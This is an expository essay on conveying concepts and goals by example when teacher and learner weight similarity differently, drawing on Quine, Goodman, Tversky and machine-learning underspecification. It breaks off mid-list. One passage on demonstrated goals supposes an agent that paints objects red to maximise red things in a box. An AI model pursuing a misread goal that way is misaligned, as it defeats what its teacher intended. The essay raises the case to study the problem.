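# Teaching concepts and goals by example without a shared standard of similarity

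## What a set of examples settles and what it leaves open

Teaching by example means conveying a concept or a goal by presenting cases of it, without stating a definition. A parent points at a spaniel and says "dog". A botanist sorts a tray of leaves while a student watches. An engineer gives a computer program ten thousand labelled photographs and has it find a rule that reproduces the labels. Philosophers call the spoken version ostensive definition, and computer scientists usually call their version supervised learning. The teacher presents a finite number of cases, and the learner must then handle new ones.

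A finite set of examples fits many concepts. Someone who hears "dog" once, in front of a spaniel, could take the word to mean dogs, pets, spaniels or animals with floppy ears. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed in the *Philosophical Investigations* that pointing at something and calling it "sepia" helps a listener who already knows that the speaker means a colour. The concept a learner infers depends on which new cases the learner considers similar to the examples, and two people, or a person and a machine, may judge similarity differently. If they do, the learner can agree with the teacher about every example and still learn a different concept.

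### Concepts, extensions and judgements of similarity

A concept, as used here, is a rule for sorting cases into those it applies to and those it does not. Its extension is the set of all cases it applies to, including cases nobody has met yet. Two descriptions can have the same extension, as "triangular figure" and "trilateral figure" do. A teacher who only wants the learner to sort cases correctly needs to convey only the extension.

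Similarity is harder to define, because whether two objects count as alike depends on what they are compared with. The usual solution is to ask only for comparisons. A triplet is one question about three objects, "is a more like b than like c?", together with its answer. An agent's similarity ordering consists of its answers to all such questions. With n objects there are n ways to pick a, and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 ways to pick the pair to compare it with, so the ordering contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 triplets. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) measures how alike two agents are by their agreement rate, the share of triplets that both answer the same way. This rate depends only on which of two objects seems nearer to a third, not on how far apart they seem, so it can be used to compare agents whose internal descriptions of the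 objects have nothing in common, such as a person and an image-recognition program.

A nearest-neighbour learner turns a similarity ordering into a concept by giving each new case the label of the most similar labelled example. The working paper *Second Order Induction* describes a similar model from psychology, in which people store past examples as points in a space with one dimension for each feature, and classify a new object by its similarity to the stored ones. Each feature has a weight that represents how much attention it gets. According to the paper, experiments show that people change these weights from task to task. An agent may therefore have different similarity orderings for different tasks, so "the learner's ordering" means the one the learner uses for the current task.

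### Eight objects and two labels

Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, give an example in which a learner has to find out which blocks are stable on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. If it attends to size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. If it attends to shape, it will conclude that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both conclusions fit what it saw, but only the first predicts that a small blue sphere will be stable.

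A teacher has eight objects, one for each combination of shape (round or square), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The teacher labels object A, which is round, red and large, "yes" and object B, which is square, blue and small, "no". Each of the eight objects may lie inside or outside a concept, so before the labels there are 2^8 = 256 possible extensions. The two labels fix two of these choices and leave 2^6 = 64 possible extensions.

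Now suppose the teacher and learner are both nearest-neighbour learners, and each measures the distance between two objects by adding the weights of the features in which the objects differ. The teacher gives shape a weight of 3, colour 1 and size 1. The learner gives shape 1, colour 3 and size 1. Object D is round, blue and large, so it differs from A only in colour, and from B in shape and size. The teacher finds that D is at distance 1 from A and 4 from B, and classifies it as a "yes". The learner finds that D is at distance 3 from A and 2 from B, and classifies it as a "no".

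| Object | Shape, colour, size | Teacher's distance to A / to B | Teacher's label | Learner's distance to A / to B | Learner's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (labelled) | round, red, large | 0 / 5 | yes | 0 / 5 | yes |
| B (labelled) | square, blue, small | 5 / 0 | no | 5 / 0 | no |
| C | round, red, small | 1 / 4 | yes | 1 / 4 | yes |
| D | round, blue, large | 1 / 4 | yes | 3 / 2 | no |
| E | round, blue, small | 2 / 3 | yes | 4 / 1 | no |
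| F | square, red, large | 3 / 2 | no | 1 / 4 | yes |
| G | square, red, small | 4 / 1 | no | 2 / 3 | yes |
| H | square, blue, large | 4 / 1 | no | 4 / 1 | no |

The teacher sorts by shape and the learner by colour, and both rules fit the two examples. The teacher and learner agree on two of the six unlabelled objects, C and H, and disagree on the other four.

The mismatch looks milder when measured over the whole ordering. Eight objects give 168 triplets. Teacher and learner give the same answer to 104 of them and opposite answers to 32. In the other 32, one party finds the two candidates equally distant and the other does not. Counting these one-sided ties as disagreement gives an agreement rate of 62 per cent, although the parties agree on only a third of the unlabelled objects. This is because only six of the 168 triplets determine how those objects are classified. Each compares one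 unlabelled object's similarity to A with its similarity to B, and the parties answer four of the six differently. An agreement rate averages over many questions that may have no bearing on the concept being taught.

A third label helps only partly. Suppose the teacher adds that D is a "yes". The learner now gets D right, but it still accepts the two square red objects, F and G. E is exactly as close to a "yes" as to a "no", and so is H, which the learner had right before the correction.

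### Why a learner needs some ordering

A learner with no standard of similarity cannot generalize from the examples. Of the 64 extensions that fit the two labels, 32 contain C and 32 do not, and the same even split holds for each of the other five unlabelled objects. A learner that treats all 64 alike therefore has as much reason to answer "yes" as "no" for any of the six. A third label reduces the 64 to 32, and these again split evenly, 16 to 16, on each remaining object. This continues until the teacher has labelled all eight objects, so the learner never infers a label it was not given.

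The learner also cannot rank pairs of objects by similarity just by counting the properties they share. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson examines an argument that Satosi Watanabe named the theorem of the ugly duckling and that the philosopher Nelson Goodman put in a shorter form. If every possible set of objects counts as a property, then any two of n objects share exactly 2^(n − 2) properties. With eight objects, every pair shares 64, so A has as many properties in common with B, which differs from it in everything, as with C, which differs from it only in size. Blumson thinks this conclusion is absurd and avoids it by weighting properties for their naturalness or importance. Some such step seems unavoidable, but it leaves the problem of choosing the weights, on which the teacher and learner in the table differ.

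In machine learning, what the learner must add to the examples is called a bias, with no criticism implied. Tom Mitchell, whom Gordon and desJardins quote, defined it in 1980 as any basis for preferring one generalization to another apart from consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins also point to the "no free lunch" results, according to which no learner does better than any other on average over all possible problems. A learner can do better only on a particular range of problems, and it does so because of its bias.

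A similarity ordering is one kind of bias, and a preference for short rules is another that can also narrow the choice. It would rule out most of the 64 extensions, such as the one that contains only A and H. It would keep "round", "red" and "large", which are equally short, so the learner would still need a way to rank the three features. The nearest-neighbour method narrows the choice in a similar way. Leaving ties aside, it can produce only four of the 64 extensions, whatever positive weights the three features have. If one weight exceeds the other two together, that feature alone decides, which gives a rule for shape, one for colour and one for size. Otherwise an object is a "yes" when it shares at least two features with A. All four extensions fit the two examples, so the choice among them depends on the weights alone.

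### Rules that fit equally well

In realistic problems the labels contain noise and the cases run to millions, so a perfect fit is too strict a condition. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use a looser one. A training procedure picks a rule f from a class F of available rules. The risk of f is the average penalty that one should expect from it on cases from the same source as the training examples:

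R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is a case, Y is its correct label, and ℓ is the penalty for answering f(X) when the answer is Y. The near-optimal set F* contains all the rules the procedure could return that have about equally low risk, which means roughly that they fit the examples about equally well.

D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified when many rules are near-optimal. This does harm when those rules have different biases and so behave differently on cases from a different source. This report uses "underspecification" only for the harmful condition, in which some near-optimal rules disagree on new cases.

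The definition refers to the source of the examples as well as the examples themselves, which matters for testing. Engineers normally check a rule on held-out cases, which come from the same source as the training examples but were not used in training. Suppose that in the teacher's source, round things happen to be red and square things happen to be blue, so only A, B, C and H ever turn up. Even with a thousand labelled examples and a thousand held-out tests, sorting by colour will score exactly as well as sorting by shape, and sixteen extensions will still fit. The held-out test gives a sound guarantee about future cases from that source, but none about a round blue object from somewhere else. D'Amour and colleagues report divergences of this kind in trained systems for vision, medicine and language.

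Underspecification is a different fault from a wrong label. If the teacher mistakenly labels G, which is square, "yes", a colleague can catch the error, and in a large collection the correct labels will usually outweigh it. In the table above, every label is right by the teacher's own concept and the learner reproduces them all, so rechecking the examples would turn up nothing. The teacher can discover that the learner has a different concept only by asking about a new object that the two of them would label differently. A teacher who checks only C and H, on which they agree, will conclude that the lesson has succeeded.

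Examples can also favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may have carried information that the rest of the photograph lacked, in which case the rule with the lowest risk had to use them. In underspecification, by contrast, the intended rule does as well as its rivals, and the learner has no reason to prefer it.

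### Goals taught by demonstration

A teacher can also convey a goal by example, by acting while the learner watches. Suppose that instead of saying "yes" or "no", the teacher puts A in a box, leaves B outside it, and asks the learner to carry on. Like a concept, a goal of this sort has an extension, which is the set of outcomes that satisfy it, and the demonstration labels two outcomes. Both "put the round things in the box" and "put the red things in the box" fit what the learner saw. With the weights from the table, the learner will box A, C and the two square red objects, and leave out the round blue ones. The learner may work fast and never drop anything, but that skill won't expose the misreading, and it lets the learner carry out the wrong goal more completely.

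A demonstration can leave even more open than a pair of labels. The learner has to work out what the teacher wanted, since the same movement put A in the box, cleared some space on the table and separated A from B. The learner will also act on its interpretation, and may create cases the teacher never considered. For example, an agent that wants as many red things in the box as possible could find a pot of red paint and use it to turn other objects red.

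To illustrate the difficulty, Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both know the materials well. They suggest that the alchemist would still learn poorly from the demonstration, and that the two would have trouble expressing their values to each other, because they represent the same substances in fundamentally different ways. The example is hypothetical, so it can't show how large the effect is in practice. But it describes a kind of mismatch that the table leaves out, since the teacher and learner there describe the objects by the same three features and differ only in the weights.

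The chemist and the alchemist differ in their world models. A world model consists of the objects, features and regularities an agent uses to represent and predict the world. An agent's world model can also change. If the learner in the table discovers that each object comes in a hollow and a solid version, the eight kinds of object become sixteen, and two labelled kinds leave 2^14 = 16,384 possible extensions instead of 64. The old weights don't include one for hollowness. Even a teacher and learner who had agreed on everything would now need to agree on a weight for hollowness, which neither had a reason to think about during the lesson.

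### Four views and two questions

There are four main views of what could settle the questions that examples leave open. One is that teacher and learner share a standard of similarity from birth. Quine (1969) held roughly this view in *Natural Kinds*, where he says such a standard is in some sense innate.

Another view is that the world supplies the standard of similarity. Spheres roll whatever their colour, so a learner that must predict what blocks will do has a reason to attend to shape, and capable learners might converge for that reason. It is less clear how this helps the teacher in the table, whose preference for shape has no such backing, since sorting by colour has no physical consequence that would correct the learner.

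Other writers make the teacher responsible for finding out how the learner sees things and choosing examples to suit. A teacher who labelled A "yes" and F "no" would have led this learner to sort by shape despite its weights, because A and F differ only in shape. Alternatively, the learner can keep both "round" and "red" as possible readings, and ask or hold back when it meets a round blue object.

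These views differ on two questions. The first is how much harm a mismatch does. Someone who believes in a shared innate standard can accept that mismatches are ruinous, provided that they are rare. An adaptive teacher relies on better examples to make up for the harm. A learner who keeps rival readings open has to ask questions and accept delays, which is worthwhile only if a wrong guess would do serious harm. The second question is whether a taught goal survives a change in the learner's world model. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine described a person's sense of similarity as something that develops and even multiplies with age, and that in science moves toward standards drawn from theory. A learner who matched the teacher during the lesson may therefore stop matching later, and will then have to decide what the old goal requires in terms that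 nobody used when teaching it.

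## The view that teaching works because people share an innate standard

Children learn the word "yellow" from a few yellow things, even though those things also fit many other concepts. In "Natural Kinds", Quine argued that this is possible because child and parent find the same things similar, and that this agreement has an innate basis.

### From rewarded responses to words

The argument starts from behavioural psychology. In a passage that *Natural kind* reproduces, Quine considers a subject who is rewarded for responding to a red circle. The subject will then respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle, because the ellipse is more like the circle. No later stimulus is identical to the rewarded one, so forming a habit always means extending a response to something new. A subject who found all stimuli equally alike would have no reason to extend it to one rather than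 another. Quine concludes that nobody could acquire a habit without some prior spacing of qualities.

Learning from experience depends on an initial spacing, so experience can change that spacing but can't supply it. Quine thought empiricists had no reason to resist this. Kemp (2017), in *Quine, publicity, and pre-established harmony*, cites a 1968 paper in which Quine agreed with Noam Chomsky that innate structure is needed. Quine held that even the strict behaviourists had recognised that the tendency to expect like to follow like comes before learning.

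Quine (1995) later distinguished two kinds of similarity in *From Stimulus to Science*. Two stimuli are receptually similar if they trigger more or less the same nerve endings in the same order. Perceptual similarity depends on what the subject does, and Quine described a way to test it. An experimenter rewards an action in situation A, penalises it in situation B, and then presents situation C. If the subject performs the action, C is more like A than like B for that subject. Each test compares one triplet of A, B and C using behaviour alone, so an experimenter can work out the similarity ordering of an animal or an infant that can't describe anything.

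Learning a word extends the same process. A child hears "yellow" applied to butter and a lemon, then tries it on a canary, and the parent approves. When the child tries it on a carrot, the parent objects. Quine describes the child as working toward a general law about when English speakers will assent to "yellow", though the child will never state it. A few cases are enough because the parent's use of the word follows the same standard of similarity as the child's guesses.

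Generalizing about nature is riskier than learning a word. A child can learn "yellow" with a standard of similarity that suits only other speakers, but needs one that suits stoves to touch one hot stove and avoid the next. Quine thought it unsurprising that members of one species should share a standard. He appealed to natural selection to explain why that standard also suits the world, because creatures that kept expecting the wrong things tended to die before they had offspring. In the passage that Evolving Thoughts reprints, Quine credits selection with the human sense of similarity only insofar as that sense fits the regularities of nature, and he claims only reasonable success for it in people's primitive inductions and expectations.

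### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" shows why a learner needs such a standard even with unlimited evidence. An object is grue if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalizations make different predictions about emeralds first examined after t.

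Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words the speaker starts with, so the time in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would think "green" the peculiar word. Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because, unlike "grue", it has a record of use in past predictions.

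Quine answers that green things form a kind and grue things do not. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green emerald resembles a blue one, even though the green one and the blue one may both be grue. People can project a predicate, which means extending it from observed cases to unobserved ones, if it is true of all and only the things of a kind. Quine applies the same idea to a puzzle from Carl Hempel. A black raven tends to confirm the law that all ravens are black. That law is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", which a green leaf should confirm, yet a green leaf doesn't seem to be evidence about ravens. On Quine's account, the leaf doesn't count because non-black things and non-ravens are too miscellaneous to form kinds.

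This answer explains one obscure notion by another, since Quine could define neither "kind" nor "similar" in purely logical terms. Natural selection also couldn't have favoured green over grue. All of our ancestors lived before t, the date in the definition of grue, so one who sorted by grue would have done as well as one who sorted by green. Quine was untroubled by the complaint that he was using inductive science to explain why induction works, because he held that philosophy has no standpoint outside science from which to judge it.

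This weakness doesn't prevent teaching. A child who took "green" to mean grue would agree with the parent about every example until t, then disagree about newly found emeralds. But a parent who sorted by grue could teach "grue" to a child who did the same, with no more examples than other parents need to teach "green". The lesson depends on their standards matching, and would work even if both standards gave poor predictions.

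### Why two people's standards should match

The argument from habit shows that every learner starts with some standard of similarity, but not that any two learners start with the same one. According to Kemp, a version of this problem bothered Quine for thirty years. Quine wanted to explain how people get from the stimulation of their senses to a theory of the world, so he tied the meaning of a simple sentence such as "Rabbit!" to the stimulation of the speaker's own nerve endings. But no two people have the same layout of nerves. If a parent's "Rabbit!" goes with one pattern of stimulation and a child's with another, it looks like a coincidence that they say it on the same occasions.

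Donald Davidson suggested tying the sentence to the rabbit, as the common cause of both responses. Quine declined because the ability to talk about rabbits was part of what he wanted to explain, so he couldn't assume it at the start. He also pointed out that sentences such as "It's cold" have no object comparable to a rabbit.

His solution, developed in papers from the 1990s, was a "preestablished harmony" of perceptual standards. He took the phrase from Leibniz, who thought that God had arranged for separate substances to stay coordinated, and he replaced God with natural selection. Suppose that the neural events an outside event produces in one person on several occasions are similar by that person's standard, and that those it produces in another person are similar by the other person's standard. If this happens with many outside events, it is evidence that the two people share their standards,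 and nobody has to compare one person's nerves with the other's. Hubálek (2025) reprints a note saying that natural selection dissolves the "disparateness of neural input into a like output."

The agreement rate avoids the same comparison, since it depends only on how two agents answer triplets. Kemp also quotes Quine on the old fantasy that one person might see every colour as its complement, which Quine said would make no difference to communication. If every colour were swapped for its complement, orange would still be more like red than like blue, and the answers to all other colour triplets would stay the same too.

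Quine used this harmony to explain how translation gets started. In his best-known thought experiment, a linguist meets a community whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Kemp explains that preestablished harmony entitles the linguist to do this "blithely", as Quine put it, because evolution has disposed both people to notice a rabbit coming into view and to ignore a random patch of sky. The linguist still has to imagine what the speaker perceives. Quine said that a parent does the same for a child who is learning to talk, so even on this view a lesson succeeds partly because of the teacher.

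Because of the harmony, linguist and speaker reach the same verdicts on the same occasions, but it can't settle whether "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, which are present on exactly the same occasions. Kemp thinks the harmony may not extend beyond obvious things such as thunder and rabbits. It probably covers the sounds of speech, since a child has to hear two utterances of "rain" as alike, but it doesn't automatically cover grammar. Quine also thought that people need each other's corrections to keep their standards from drifting. In *From Stimulus to Science* he follows Wittgenstein in observing that a person could treat each sensation as having the same quality as the last while small differences added up to a large one, a drift that public naming stops.

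### Similar in what respect?

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), Goodman argued that similarity is useless for seven philosophical tasks, including explaining how people make predictions. The future will resemble the past in some respect whatever happens, since even a blue emerald after t would resemble the earlier ones in being grue. Goodman also denied that similarity can be measured by counting common properties.

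Quine had already made the point about counting in "Natural Kinds". By Watanabe's theorem, if every set of objects counts as a property, then any two of n objects share the same number of properties. This is because, for any two objects a and b, a set that contains both may include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects, so there are 2^(n − 2) such sets. By the same reasoning, 2^(n − 2) sets contain neither object, and the other 2^(n − 1) contain exactly one. Counting the properties that two objects both lack, or those in which they differ, would therefore also produce a tie in every triplet.

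Counting only genuine features, such as shape and colour, would break the ties, but someone has to choose the features. We could call a block "matched" if it is round and red, or square and blue. A block's shape and whether it is matched then determine its colour. For example, a square, matched block must be blue. But counting shape and matchedness gives different similarities from counting shape and colour, as the following comparison with a round red block shows.

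| Block | Differences in shape and colour | Differences in shape and matchedness |
|---|---|---|
| Round, blue | 1 | 1 |
| Square, red | 1 | 2 |
| Square, blue | 2 | 1 |

In the first vocabulary, the round red block is more like the square red block than the square blue one. In the second, it is more like the square blue one. "Matched" may seem artificial, just as "grue" does, but anyone who calls either artificial is already using some standard of what belongs together.

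Goodman concluded that calling two things similar conveys very little until someone names the respect in which they are similar, and that the word "similar" is then superfluous. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the bags' shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their destination and ownership. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight*, reads Goodman as allowing that facts about nature can make a class relevant to someone. On this reading, Goodman denies only that we can say anything general beyond the fact that some kinds are relevant for some purposes.

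Quine can accept much of this. He agreed that similarity has no satisfactory definition, and treated it as a disposition that experiments with rewards can reveal. A subject who carries a response over from the red circle to the pink ellipse shows which differences count for less, without naming any respect in which the two are alike. The airport example is a bigger problem for him, because the bystander, the pilot and the passenger share an evolutionary history but group the bags differently. If a person's weights change from task to task, a teacher and a learner have no single ordering to share.

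### Asymmetry and context

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky presented evidence that human judgements of similarity don't behave like distances in a mental space. According to Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, the two main findings were that these judgements are asymmetric and that they depend on context.

Distance is the same in both directions, and similarity is not. Tversky asked 69 people to choose between "North Korea is similar to Red China" and "Red China is similar to North Korea", and 66 of them chose the former. He proposed a formula that allows for this:

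s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features that a person associates with a and b, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. If α is larger than β, the features that only a, the subject of the comparison, has lower the similarity more than those that only b has. Suppose the shared features score 4, those only North Korea has score 1, those only China has score 5, and θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Then the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 2.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, because China has more features that North Korea lacks.

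Asymmetry in similarity judgments is only a weak objection to the idea that people share a similarity ordering. In a triplet judgment, a person compares object a with b and with c, so the similarity of a to b need not equal that of b to a. Two people can give the same answers to every triplet even if no set of distances could reproduce those answers.

Context is a bigger problem for this view, because changing one option can reverse which of two others people find more similar to something. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14 per cent chose Sweden, 26 per cent Norway and 60 per cent Hungary. Norway may have taken some of Sweden's share, but the two together received only 40 per cent, less than Sweden had received alone.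 Tversky proposed that people attend to whatever feature best divides the options. Poland and Hungary were both communist countries, so politics divided the first list well and put Austria with Sweden. Norway and Sweden are both Nordic, so geography divided the second list better and put Austria with Hungary.

Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a distance model can cope with such effects if its weights are allowed to change. In the simplest version of his model, the distance between two objects in context c is

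d(a, b | c) = Σ w_m(c) |a_m − b_m|

where a_m is the position of object a on dimension m and w_m(c) is the attention that the dimension gets in that context. Born and colleagues report that with weights of this kind, geometric similarity fits both people's similarity judgements and their classifications very well. The eight blocks already use this formula. Their teacher and their learner could be one person looking for something that rolls in the morning and for something that goes with the curtains in the afternoon.

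Born and colleagues applied this idea to image-recognition programs. They used an existing collection of human judgements in which each participant saw nine photographs in a grid and picked the two most similar to the one in the centre. They turned each trial into six problems, each made up of the two chosen photographs and one of the six rejected ones, with the central photograph as context. The program had to identify the rejected photograph as the odd one out. In one example, the three photographs show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the program picks the dog, since the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. With a deer as context, the canoe is the odd one out according to people's choices, and the program that takes context into account also picks it.

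That program represents each photograph as a list of numbers x and computes the similarity of photographs i and j in context c as

s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

where A_c is a table of weights that the program calculates from the context photograph. If A_c had entries only on its diagonal, it would simply stretch or shrink individual dimensions, as Nosofsky's weights do. The other entries let the program emphasise combinations of dimensions. Born and colleagues tested six image-recognition models, and for all of them the context-sensitive version predicted the human choices best. The improvement over a version without context reached 15 per cent. Some improvement was to be expected, because participants had chosen the two photographs for their likeness to the central one, and a program that doesn't see the central photograph lacks the information that guided the choice. The experiment therefore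 shows that changing weights can capture an effect of context that is built into the task. Tversky's result, in which an irrelevant alternative changed people's answers, is better evidence that such effects are common outside it.

If weights depend on context, a teacher and a learner need more than a shared ordering. They need the same rule for getting from a context to a set of weights, and they have to recognise that they are in the same context. A parent may be sorting blocks by whether they roll while the child is thinking about which ones look nice together. They could then disagree about a round blue block even if each would sort exactly as the other does in the other's context. The blogger behind Evolving Thoughts, who broadly agrees with Quine, made a similar amendment in a comment below the passage from "Natural Kinds". He suggested that people inherit dispositions to form similarity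 metrics rather than the metrics themselves.

This amendment reconciles Quine's view with Tversky's evidence, but makes the view harder to test. If two people judge similarity differently, a defender can always suggest that they had different contexts in mind. An experimenter can rule this out only by fixing the purpose of the comparison in advance.

### Similar judgements, different names

Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999), in *Knowing versus Naming*, tested whether people who see the same similarities also use words for the same things. Speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese named 60 common containers, including bottles and jars. They also sorted the containers by physical similarity, similarity of function or overall similarity, as instructed. These instructions answer part of Goodman's complaint because they specify the respect in which the containers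 should be compared.

The three groups largely agreed about which containers were alike, but their names grouped the containers differently. Going by the most common name for each object, English speakers used seven names, Spanish speakers fifteen and Chinese speakers five. English speakers called 19 of the objects "jar", 16 "bottle" and 15 "container". Spanish speakers called 28 *frasco*, and Chinese speakers called 40 *ping*. The boundaries of one language also cut across those of another, so the languages don't simply divide the same groups more or less finely.

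A shared standard of similarity is therefore not sufficient for sharing concepts. Chinese and English speakers find the same containers alike, but a Chinese speaker who sees a few examples of "bottle" will still misclassify some other containers. The reason is probably historical, since speakers of each language extend a name from one object to a neighbouring one, or keep it when the object changes its form. In the blocks example, suppose that teacher and learner both give shape a weight of 3, and that convention applies some word to A, C, D and H, but not to E. With only A and B labelled, the learner will wrongly include E, which is round, and wrongly leave out H, which is square. The learner has to be told about both exceptions, even though the two agree on every triplet. Quine's "yellow" is an easy case because its extension closely follows the similarity of colours.

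Conversely, *Avoiding Conflict* cautions that people can give matching answers on similarity tasks without having the same concepts, because the answers are only the observable result of whatever structure produces them.

### Hidden differences between speakers of one language

Speakers of one language may also differ among themselves. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States to judge similarity among either ten animals, such as the finch and the whale, or ten politicians, such as Abraham Lincoln and Donald Trump. Each participant got one target and compared it with all 36 pairs of the other nine. For example, participants whose target was the finch were asked, "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question appeared twice so that the researchers could measure how consistent people were. Participants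 also estimated how many people out of a hundred would agree with each answer.

People gave the same answer on both occasions 88 per cent of the time. Agreement between people was much lower. Marti and colleagues report an average of 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent across words, and say that two randomly chosen people are as likely to disagree as to agree. This can't be literally correct. When people choose between two answers, the average agreement over all pairs of people is lowest when they divide evenly, at about 50 per cent, which is far above 33. The figures must therefore measure something other than simple agreement, so they don't show how often two people differ.

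The main analysis used a statistical model to sort the participants for each word into groups with similar patterns of answers. The model was biased towards fewer groups and allowed for the 12 per cent of answers that changed on repetition. With around a hundred participants for each word, it found between 5 and 13 groups per word for the animals and between 9 and 19 for the politicians. Two randomly chosen people had a 14 to 70 per cent chance of belonging to the same group for the animals, and a 13 to 33 per cent chance for the politicians.

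In a follow-up experiment, 1,000 other participants answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as "Is a finch smart?" The model again found several groups for every word, 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

These results are a problem for the view that people share a complete similarity ordering, but less so for the amended view. Participants weren't told in what respect to compare the finch, the whale and the penguin. One may have thought of size and another of habitat, and each may have kept to that choice for the whole session. Each would then have answered very consistently but very differently from the other, even if they would have agreed completely if told which respect to use. The 88 per cent doesn't rule this out, because both rounds of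 questions came in the same session. The feature questions reduce this worry but don't remove it because, as Marti and colleagues acknowledge, people may have understood words such as "interesting" differently.

People can also belong to different groups for "finch" and still agree about which birds are finches. Very few people need to compare a finch with a whale to decide what to call it. Only six of the 168 triplets in the eight-block example mattered to the lesson, and an experiment that samples triplets about a word in this way may mostly pick ones that don't matter to how people use the word.

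The participants' estimates of agreement are harder to explain away. At every level of true agreement up to about 80 per cent, people expected roughly two thirds of others to answer as they did, even when almost nobody else gave their answer. The difference between the groups might come from different contexts or different concepts, but in either case people were unaware of it. A teacher who was equally unaware would have no reason to check whether the learner had understood.

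### How much sharing a lesson needs

Teaching by example doesn't require two people to share a whole similarity ordering. If it did, the people in the study of animals and politicians could hardly have learned the names from each other. *Avoiding Conflict* goes further and argues that speakers can coordinate without having the same concepts. But to get beyond the examples, the learner needs some agreement with the teacher about the comparisons that decide new cases, under the weights that suit the occasion. They may agree on anything from none to all of those comparisons. When they agree on few, they need more examples, or corrections like the parent's objection to the carrot.

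Quine's explanation is most convincing for the earliest lessons. A child learning "yellow" or "rabbit" has had little time to acquire a standard of similarity from other people, and must already find some of the right things alike. The explanation is less convincing for "bottle", where a language has its own conventions, and for politicians, since natural selection can't have given anyone a standard for comparing them. Marti and colleagues found more groups for the politicians than for the animals, as one would expect if the shared part of the standard mainly covers things that mattered to our ancestors. The result doesn't confirm that explanation, though, because people also learn about politicians from more partisan sources than they do about animals.

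How far the harmony extends beyond human beings depends on how natural selection produced it. Perhaps only one spacing of qualities works well in this world, in which case any successful learner should arrive at something like it. Or perhaps many spacings work about equally well, and people share theirs because they inherited it from the same ancestors. Kemp describes Quine as appealing to both common needs and a common environment, which leaves both possibilities open. Kemp also remarks that we ought to be able to translate porpoises, if their squeaks amount to a language. That hope would be reasonable if only one spacing works well. If the match comes from common ancestry, it should weaken as the relationship becomes more distant, and we would have no reason to expect an unrelated learner to share our standard.

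## The view that the world gives capable learners the same standard

If only one standard of similarity works well in this world, a learner can arrive at it without human ancestors. Evolution, which Quine appealed to, would be one way to reach it, and training a computer program would be another. The more kinds of events a learner has to predict, the fewer ways of grouping things will work for all of them. Two learners that predict almost everything well should therefore group things in almost the same way, wherever they started. A teacher could then show examples to a capable nonhuman learner and expect much the same result as with a child.

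### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis developed one version of this view in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984). Lewis accepted that every set of things counts as a property, but thought that only a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other and owe their causal powers to it. The perfectly natural properties are those that a finished physics would list, perhaps mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the more complicated their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Colours are therefore less natural than mass and charge, and grue is less natural than the colours. This breaks the symmetry between "green" and "grue", because definitions have to start from physics rather than from the words a speaker grew up with.

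Lewis held that what a word means depends partly on naturalness. A speaker's use of a word always fits many properties, and the word refers to the one that best combines fit with naturalness. "Green" therefore means green, even though every use so far also fits grue. He treated desires in the same way. Someone's behaviour may fit a desire for a long life just as well as it fits a desire for something stranger if one was born on a Monday and a long life otherwise. Lewis held that the simpler desire is the right one to attribute.

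Lewis's theory gives examples a default reading, but it doesn't make a learner adopt that reading. The learner in the block example later says "yes" to square red objects. Its use of the word then fits "red" far better than "round", so on Lewis's theory the learner's word means red and the teacher's means round. The theory describes their misunderstanding correctly but doesn't prevent it. It would help a teacher only if there were a reason to think that learners' habits follow natural properties.

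### Variables that any good model must contain

John Wentworth, a researcher in the theory of agents, has proposed that many different minds will pick out the same "natural abstractions" because the world allows only certain compact summaries. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a related result. A latent is a variable, such as the temperature of a gas, that an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Quine had pointed out that two models can make identical predictions with quite different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can still be certain that its latent can be translated into the other's terms.

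Two agents, Alice and Bob, each model two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice uses a latent Λ_A and Bob uses Λ_B. The result involves three conditions:

- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
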